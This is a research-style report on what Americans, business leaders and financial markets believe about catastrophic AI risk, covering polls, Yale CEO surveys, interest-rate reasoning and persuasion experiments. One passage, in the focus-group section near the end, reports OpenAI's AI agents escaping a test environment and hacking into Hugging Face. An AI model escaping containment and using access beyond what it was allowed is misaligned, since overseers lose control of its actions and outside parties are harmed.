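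Fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between threats than express concern when asked about AI alone. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. 16% picked robots or AI, while 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The two results are compatible, since someone can worry about a threat without putting it in their top three.

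Some questions include a condition that makes it easier to agree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 Americans in the autumn of 2025. Half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects developers to use proper safeguards could agree without expecting any harm.

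### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about human survival in September and October 2026, soon after people in the AI industry issued a series of public warnings. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives detailed results from a poll the research firm Public First carried out for Politico. Quinnipiac's results come from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the results from ABC and its partners come from the October poll already mentioned.

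| Poll | Dates | Who answered | What they were asked about | Strongest answers | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant | 63%, with 26% "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73%, with 35% "somewhat" |
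| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults from a random-sample panel | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk | – |

The headline figures range from 33% to 73%, mostly because pollsters differed in how many mild answers they added to the strong ones. The shares giving the strongest answers were similar, at 37%, 38% and 33%. Because the pollsters used different samples and wording, this agreement is good evidence that about a third of Americans were seriously worried that autumn. What the people who chose "moderate" or "somewhat" believed is much less clear.

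A Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn found that 62% thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. More than three years earlier, 61% had told the same pollsters that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The wording changed, so the two figures do not prove that opinion stayed the same. Both polls asked whether AI could do these things, not whether it will. Politico fairly summarised its result in the same terms, with 63% saying that AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

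None of these polls measured a probability. One person might call a 2% chance of extinction a high risk because the stakes are so great, while another might call a 20% chance moderate. The questions also gave no date, so it is unclear whether respondents were thinking of the next decade or the distant future. Rethink Priorities did specify time frames in April 2023, when it asked 2,444 Americans about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50.

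Some of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll may fear a dictator or a terrorist with powerful AI more than AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same order of concern in a September poll of 2,051 adults, although most respondents worried about both.

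The autumn polls differ on how much this fear divides the parties. In October, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI in general very serious. But in the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party. A year earlier, Travis M. of the research site Clearer Thinking had found that political leaning had no significant effect on overall concern. The divide seems real but new, and smaller among the most frightened people.

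### Which harms worry people more?

When pollsters ask about several harms together, extinction usually comes near the bottom. In the October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%. In a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

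Annenberg's 2026 surveys asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, but not about extinction. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy (69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one), followed by children's safety online and jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected AI to help (57%) than to harm (16%). Much of the public's worry therefore concerns things that AI already affects. Most AI researchers also worry more about false information than about extinction.

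People may rank extinction below hacking because hacking happens every day and seems more likely, so the lower rank does not show that they consider extinction less important. It is remarkable that a third of the population sees a high risk of extinction, even if two-thirds see a high risk of job losses.

Most polls show that people have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found 79% when it asked about the next ten years. Americans are less worried about their own work. In Annenberg's February and March survey, only 29% were worried that they might lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. YouGov found that the share of workers who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31% between August 2024 and June 2025. People may think AI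 threatens other people's jobs more than their own, or they may be repeating what they have heard about the economy while judging their own workplace from experience.

Many people worry about less extreme forms of losing control of AI. In August 2025, 67% of Americans were concerned that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). That is close to the 71% concerned that it would put too many people out of work permanently.

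### Concern and salience

Far fewer people bring up AI unprompted. At the end of 2025, about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. A newer poll found a higher figure, but it asked a different question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes the poll, which the magazine The Argument conducted among 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Only 6% listed AI among their top two issues, though 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

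More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two priorities. This group made up a quarter of all voters. Only about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and chose AI, so most of those who chose AI were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs or data centres.

The headline's "don't care" is too harsh. Some voters may believe that extinction is far off, or that no politician could prevent it, and so vote on issues where they might make a difference. Others may have answered "likely" without much thought. The poll cannot show which explanation is more common, but it is a good reason not to treat every worried answer as a settled belief.

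People are more likely to support action when a pollster suggests it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Politico found that 48% favoured a pause in developing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. Support for a pause does not seem to depend heavily on wording. In April 2023, YouGov gave random groups three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question included technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

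### Speed and the gap with experts

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans said in February that AI was moving too fast, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow. Respondents were judging whether the pace is desirable, not predicting what AI will be able to do.

The public still has a modest view of what AI can do. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Gallup found that Americans considered AI worse than people at every task it had asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. Fewer thought so in 2026, but most of those who changed their minds now considered AI about as good as people, not better. Even for helping students with homework, only 29% thought AI was better. People can hold this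 view and still fear future systems, but it may make warnings about superintelligence harder to believe.

Experts are much more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect. In February 2026, only 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 57.5% of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a positive effect on the United States that spring. The public also leans heavily towards wanting slower AI progress, while AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were almost evenly split between wanting faster progress, slower progress and the current pace.

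The gap on extinction is much harder to measure. In the December 2024 survey, 26% of AI researchers gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If the third of Americans who see a "high risk" mean a chance of about 25%, the public and the researchers are not far apart, but if they mean 80%, the public is far more frightened. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both groups the same question, with the same date and a numerical answer.

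In spring 2026, experts and the public answered the same question about the software tasks AI would complete by the end of the year, and their forecasts were close. Disagreement about whether AI will be good for people therefore need not come from disagreement about how fast it will improve.

### Other countries

Most detailed polling on extinction is American, and surveys elsewhere more often cover trust, privacy and jobs. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that almost four in ten people worldwide believed AI would compromise their privacy, compared with 46% in Europe and 51% in North America. It also reports more anxiety about AI in advanced industrial societies, where people associate it with job losses, bias and false information.

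In the same survey, about half of respondents (51%) had confidence in AI built for specific tasks, such as translation or filtering spam. Confidence was lower when the question mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". The difference may partly reflect the wording, but the terms also refer to different technologies, and it is reasonable to trust a spam filter more than a machine that could outthink everyone.

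In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*, a strong majority of people around the world, including two in three of those under 35, said they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway. In Britain, worry has kept growing since the jump in 2023, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026).

International comparisons need particular care because pollsters often conduct them online. Ipsos (2026), for example, surveyed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, with funding from Google. An online sample in India or Brazil leaves out people without internet access, who are likely to be poorer and to have used AI less. Some of the apparent differences between countries may therefore come from differences in who answered.

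## What do business leaders believe about advanced AI, and what do their actions show?

In June 2023, 42% of the chief executives who answered a poll at a Yale University event said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years. The figure became famous, and several journalists misreported it. Most later surveys of executives have been about ordinary business risks, such as hacking and wasted investment. These executives' companies have kept buying AI.

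### The 2023 Yale poll

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, regularly brings chief executives together to discuss current events and polls them at these summits. The June 2023 summit was online and by invitation only. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 119 chief executives answered the poll, including those of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
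|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity in five years | 8% | 10 |
| AI could destroy humanity in ten years | 34% | 40 |
| This could never happen, and they were "not worried" | 58% | 69 |

The first two answers are only about what AI could do. No answer suited people who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years, or people who thought this was possible within ten years but too unlikely to worry about.

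Gizmodo's headline *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* changed "could" to "will". The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) attributed the belief to the "vast majority" of chief executives, although most of them had chosen the opposite answer. *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, in the trade magazine Chief Executive, was more accurate, but its phrase "expected it might" still makes a possibility sound like a forecast.

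The sample was small and far from random. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) report in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* that 200 chief executives attended the summit, so the 119 who answered were about 60% of them. The attendees ran large companies and had accepted an invitation to an event about AI. Even a random sample of 119 would have had a margin of error of about 9 points.

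News reports also disagree about a second question. Egan writes that 42% thought the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% thought it was not. Chief Executive reports that 42% said yes and 58% said no when asked whether AI could have catastrophic implications. Most executives took the danger seriously in Egan's version but dismissed it in Chief Executive's. Yale gave its results to CNN, where Egan works, so Egan's version is probably more reliable. If it is correct, at least 16% of the executives (58 + 58 − 100) thought both that the catastrophe was not overstated and that AI could never destroy humanity. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind or answered in a hurry.

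The executives agreed much more about the benefits, with 87% saying the opportunity was not overstated. Sonnenfeld and Tian wrote almost entirely about practical uses, such as pricing insurance and managing supply chains, and rejected both "optimistic hype" and "alarmist fatalism". Some executives doubted that AI would advance very far. Robert Bradway, who ran the drug company Amgen, said a computer that came up with a completely new biological pathway was "still fantasy".

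### The later Yale polls

At his June 2025 summit, which more than 150 chief executives attended, Sonnenfeld asked about investment in AI rather than its threat to human survival. *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) reports that 60% did not think hype had led to overinvestment, while the other 40% were worried and expected a correction soon. These answers don't show whether the executives thought AI was harmless or deadly.

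He returned to the subject of catastrophe at a private meeting in Washington in September 2026. A few days earlier, President Donald Trump had written that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The Indonesian site jabarpos.id relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the meeting in *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*. In a quick poll, 93% said Trump was wrong to call the catastrophic danger a hoax. While 88% wanted him to raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China's president, Xi Jinping, about three-quarters expected him not to press for shared limits.

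The questions behind the 42% and 93% figures were very different, so the rise does not mean that fear among executives has doubled. A person can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still reject the word "hoax", and even some of the 58% who were "not worried" in 2023 might have rejected it. The group was also small. The Journal mentions dozens of executives, and Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) reports that 70 answered at the equivalent meeting a year earlier.

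The executives were not mostly Trump's political opponents, though dislike of him could still have influenced the result. The Independent quotes Sonnenfeld as saying in 2025 that his groups were about 70 to 75% Republican. Many of the executives in Washington came from industries far from Silicon Valley, including the heads of the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning. Many were reluctant to contradict the administration in public, so an anonymous poll may be a better guide to their opinions than their speeches. Few of those present seem to have thought the danger imaginary, but nobody asked them how likely they thought it was.

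### Catastrophe or ordinary business risk?

Larger surveys cover a much wider range of executives but seldom include questions about catastrophe. The accounting firm KPMG asked 1,400 chief executives about threats to growth, according to People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty*. Egon Zehnder, a firm that recruits executives, asked 843 about the challenges they faced. The Conference Board, a business research group, asked more than 750 whether AI would harm their companies in 2026, as reported in *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026).

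Two annual surveys cover risk specialists as well as executives. The World Economic Forum polls more than a thousand people from business, government, universities and charities for its *Global Risks Report*, and the insurer Allianz polls more than 3,000 risk managers, brokers and other insurance specialists for its *Risk Barometer*.

| Who answered | Subject | Result | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
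| Yale summit, June 2023 | Whether AI could destroy humanity within ten years | 42% said it could | Extinction |
| Yale meeting, September 2026 | Whether catastrophic danger from AI is a hoax | 93% said it is not | Catastrophe |
| *Global Risks Report* 2026 | Severity of "adverse outcomes" of AI | 30th over two years, 5th over ten | Mixed |
| *Risk Barometer* 2026 | The most important business risks | AI 2nd, up from 10th a year earlier | Business |
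| KPMG, 2026 | The greatest threat to growth | Cybersecurity first, at 31% | Business |
| Egon Zehnder, 2026 | Adoption and impact of AI | 48% called it an extremely critical challenge, up from 37% | Business |
| Conference Board, January 2026 | AI's effect on the company in 2026 | 30% expected harm, and 38% in the United States | Business |

The *Global Risks Report* comes closest to measuring long-term fear. Its respondents ranked "adverse outcomes" of AI far higher over ten years than over two, so they evidently expect the danger to grow. But the term includes harm to individuals, businesses and economies, so a respondent might have been thinking of unemployment or of extinction.

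The word "risk" can be misleading in the other surveys. CIO Dive reports that chief executives in another Conference Board survey named AI the biggest risk to their industries for the first time, ahead of geopolitical turmoil and cyberattacks. In the same quarter, the share who planned to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35%, and their confidence improved. This makes sense if they meant the risk that a competitor would use AI better than they did.

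In 2025, 72% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed at least one significant AI risk in their annual reports, up from 12% in 2023, according to an analysis by the Conference Board and the data firm ESGAUGE. Companies most often cited damage to their reputation, followed by cybersecurity. American companies must tell investors about risks that could seriously affect the business, and investors may sue if they leave one out. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list remote dangers. The increase also partly reflects wider use of AI. The same caution applies to the share prospectus that Anthropic issued in 2026. A warning of catastrophe in such a document shows that the company considers the danger worth disclosing, but it does not include a probability.

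### AI company heads and other executives

The heads of AI companies have said much more about catastrophe than other executives have. Sonnenfeld and Henriques cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic as giving a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The Yale polls give no such probability, though "really badly" could include many outcomes besides extinction. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for slower development of the most powerful systems. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’* describes Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI companies most of their chips, presenting clashing views at the same conference that month.

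AI company heads have inside knowledge and a financial stake in how people see AI, so a single figure for "business leaders" should not combine them with other executives.

Executives outside the AI industry disagree widely about how fast the technology will advance. Rob Hornby, joint head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told the June 2025 Yale summit that "AGI is just not close". In September 2026, Dan Schulman, who runs the telephone company Verizon, said he expected AGI within 18 months, according to *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI improved a great deal in the 15 months between the two statements, which may explain part of the difference.

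Most executives seem to expect something less dramatic than Schulman does. *A Path for CEOs on AI* (Associations Now, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which 48% of chief executives believed that AI could handle some decisions without human intervention by 2030. They could believe that without expecting anything close to AGI. Even so, many are already reorganising their companies. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a KPMG survey of American chief executives in which 53% planned to cut staff in some areas and 86% were redesigning jobs. These plans are evidence that executives take AI's capabilities seriously, but little evidence of whether they fear losing control of it.

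### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets reflect the decisions of far more people than any poll of executives, and those people have money at stake. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high.

Their reasoning starts with why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to put money aside today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If enough people felt either way, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend. Rates should therefore rise whether people expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill them. Economists usually write the relationship as:

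*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
- *θ* (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.
- *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.

Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year. The real interest rate is then 1% + 1 × 2%, or 3%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year, the rate rises to 11%. If *θ* were 2, it would rise to 21%.

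The yearly chance of extinction is added to *ρ*, because lenders gain nothing from a loan if they die before it is repaid. If people expect 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction every year, the interest rate is (1 + 5) + 1 × 2, or 8%.

Actual rates have been far lower. The American government sells 30-year bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. That yield was about 1.5% in January 2023, when the three economists first published their argument, and about 2.5% in 2025. The economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether safe or disastrous. They also found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which supports the formula's main assumption.

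But these rates are much better evidence against a confident belief in transformative AI than against a moderate one. Suppose that growth stays at 2% for ten years, and that AI may then raise it to 10% for the following twenty. Alternatively, suppose that growth stays at 2% throughout but that humanity may die out within the thirty years. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, the 30-year rate would be:

| What investors believe | 30-year real rate |
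|---|---|
| Growth of 2% throughout, with no risk of extinction | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of the boom | 3.6% |
| 50% chance of the boom | 4.7% |
| The boom is certain | 8.3% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 30 years | 3.4% |
| 50% chance of extinction within 30 years | 5.3% |

A 20% chance of a boom adds only 0.6 points to rates, because people would value the bond's payment much less if they were already rich. Most of the bond's value today comes from the possibility that the boom never happens. A 10% chance of extinction, the median in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, adds less than half a point even if all of that risk falls within thirty years. Rates rose by about a full point between early 2023 and 2025, but inflation and government borrowing could easily explain that. So even if investors agreed with the median AI researcher about extinction, no one could tell from the bond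 market.

The formula also leaves out things that might keep rates low. It treats everyone as one average person, but the gains from AI might go mostly to a few owners of capital. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI has reason to save more, as does an investor who wants to own as much as possible before the boom begins, and more saving pushes rates down. Even without AI, the formula with ordinary values gives a rate of 3%, which is higher than the American government was paying, so its exact predictions are not very reliable.

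Another objection is that investors may be wrong. The economists reply that anyone who expects transformative AI can profit by betting that rates will rise, and that the bet can succeed as soon as other investors change their minds, even before AI arrives. If the real rate rose from 2.5% to 5.5%, a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. But the bet could lose money for years first, and few professional investors can risk looking wrong for that long. Superforecasters and AI researchers both underestimated recent progress, so investors may well have done the same.

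AI-related shares, however, had provided 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, according to an estimate cited by Sonnenfeld and Henriques. Low interest rates and expensive AI shares are compatible if investors expect AI to be very profitable without transforming the whole economy.

### Why executives might fear AI and still invest

Executives can sincerely call AI a possible threat to humanity and still buy more of it, because most of them buy it to answer customers or write software, not to build superintelligence. Similarly, a hospital director can worry about engineered viruses and still buy laboratory equipment.

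Competition is the best-supported explanation. In a survey of 640 chief executives by the consulting firm BCG, described by the World Economic Forum (2026), half thought their job stability depended on getting AI right that year. Associations Now reports that 61% of chief executives in a BCG survey said their boards were rushing into AI. In a survey by the software company Dataiku, 80% felt their jobs were at risk if they could not show clear gains from AI within the year. BCG and Dataiku both sell help with AI, so they benefit from such findings, but the answers fit what executives are doing.

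Business leaders are spending heavily on AI even when the returns are poor. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) reports that only 12% of the 4,454 chief executives surveyed by the accounting firm PwC said AI had both cut costs and raised revenue. Gizmodo (2025) reports that 68% of the more than 350 heads of public companies surveyed by the advisory firm Teneo in late 2025 planned to spend more on AI the next year, although fewer than half of their projects had earned back their cost. Wilkins's *CEOs Say Yeah, AI Might Be a Bubble* reports that a quarter of the 100 American executives surveyed by KPMG thought AI spending was a bubble, but 80% planned to invest heavily. If executives will spend on AI despite doubting that it will be profitable, their spending is weak evidence that they aren't worried about humanity's survival.

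The same pressure affects the companies that build the most powerful systems. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September 2026 depended on the whole industry accepting them. If one developer stopped alone, it would lose customers and staff, and its rivals might reach the same dangerous point a few months later. Altman criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are. Both positions are consistent with sincere fear, but Amodei's also gives a company a respectable reason to keep building these systems.

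Each company that buys AI bears only a small share of the responsibility for its risks. If one company's purchases raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, the added danger to its chief executive would be negligible, but across eight billion people it would amount to eight expected deaths. The executive benefits from the purchase while almost all of the risk falls on other people. This imbalance is a standard explanation of pollution and probably applies here too, but nobody has tested whether executives reason this way about AI.

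Short tenure may also make chief executives less concerned about distant risks. Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026) reports that chief executives of large companies spend half of their planning time on the next year or less, and that 11% of chief executives were replaced in 2025. If that rate continued and everyone had the same chance of leaving, only about 31% would still be in their jobs after ten years (0.89¹⁰). Most would no longer be responsible for their company when a danger ten years away arrived, but it would still affect them personally. Short tenure therefore explains neglect of a company's distant future better than it explains indifference to extinction. No survey has compared executives who expect to leave soon with those who expect to stay.

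Many executives may think a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely, which would make their Yale answers consistent with their spending. Others may trust the technology more than critics think they should. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes a survey in which executives were twice as likely as ordinary workers to do so. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to ask the same executives how likely they think a catastrophe is, when they think it might happen and what they plan to invest.

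Executives' precautions would be better evidence of how they respond to danger than their spending. In the Dataiku survey, 57% said that an AI failure could cause a crisis that damaged their brand or their customers' trust. Yet EY (2026), a survey of senior executives responsible for AI, found that companies were introducing autonomous AI systems faster than they were developing controls for them. This danger is near, it would hurt the company itself, and the company could act without waiting for anyone else. If companies are slow to guard even against this danger, their failure to act on the risk of extinction is poor evidence that their leaders do not believe in it.

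## How do people without technical training decide whom to believe?

Few people can check for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so they have to go by how convincing an argument sounds, whether they trust the person making it, and what they have seen AI do. In experiments, a single warning usually makes people a little more worried, at least for the next hour. A real incident may persuade people who are unmoved by AI executives' opinions. Most Americans distrust those executives, yet many of the same people share their fears.

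### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Don Howard and other critics argued that talk of an apocalypse distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

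Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

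| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the two figures for catastrophe and the 0.18 rise in February were statistically significant. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Even people who had just read about extinction remained more concerned about present harms.

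The effect on fear of catastrophe is real but small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It is also hard to interpret because the question combined what AI "will cause" with what it might "be capable of causing", so someone could give a higher rating without expecting a catastrophe.

Other evidence suggests that worrying about one danger of AI does not make people worry less about the others. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. People who worried more about any one problem tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. People therefore seem to have a general level of worry about AI.

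Governments and foundations are different, because they have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the headline experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Critics could still be right that they do.

### How far does one warning move people?

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, tested how real news articles and videos affected people's views of the danger from AI. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed events that might cause extinction, before and after. Depending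 on the item, 26% to 64% ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

Everyone in these surveys saw a warning, so there was no control group. Some participants may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the survey was about. Georgiadis did not test how long the effect lasted, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

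AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is a rougher but more revealing test. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main survey, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

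One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. How compelling people found an argument was therefore a poor guide to whether it gave them a reason to worry.

In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 participants lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", and the rounds were not a proper experiment on counterarguments, but they suggest that much of a warning's effect may depend on whether people also hear the case against it.

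The content of a warning seems to matter more than its style. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found little or no difference in opinion between Americans who read articles saying that AI "thinks" or "decides", language critics often complain makes it sound human, and those who read articles without such language. A separate group of 97 people who read excerpts about catastrophic risks came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for safety testing was about 37 times more probable if the reading had an effect than if it had none.

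The same excerpts had no clear effect on whether readers thought people might lose control of AI. A frightening article can evidently make people think worse of AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger it describes.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a 13-minute talk, he spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

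The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. This jump overstates the change, as in the surveys of AI researchers. In this case, the reason is that people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

People who knew least about the subject moved most:

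| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among the others makes sense, because people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. That is less reassuring, since an hour with one side's leading advocate is a weak basis for confidence on such a hard question.

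These results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. Audience members were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates.

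The surveys had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments rather than from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the rest, the true effect was smaller than the measured one.

### Which warnings persuade people?

Some campaigners think that extinction is the wrong subject for warnings about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. Even people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction only fourth.

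Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, so they measured how appealing messages were rather than whether people believed them. A person may accept that AI could cause extinction and still find a message about their children more moving. The team blames the poor result on fear of death, difficulty with exponential growth and a lack of personal experience, but the message test measured none of these.

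Appeals to authority have also done badly. Of the eleven arguments AI Impacts tested, the least effective was that many experts are worried. One reader of the results suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the argument gave 5% as an example of their risk estimates, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

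For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event. OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

This is only suggestive. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference in responses. But people can reasonably give more weight to something that has happened than to the opinion of someone they distrust.

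Participants were just as sceptical of forecasts of dramatic benefits as of forecasts of disaster. Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, and people did not believe its claims of huge improvements in health, food production and the economy.

### What would change a forecaster's mind?

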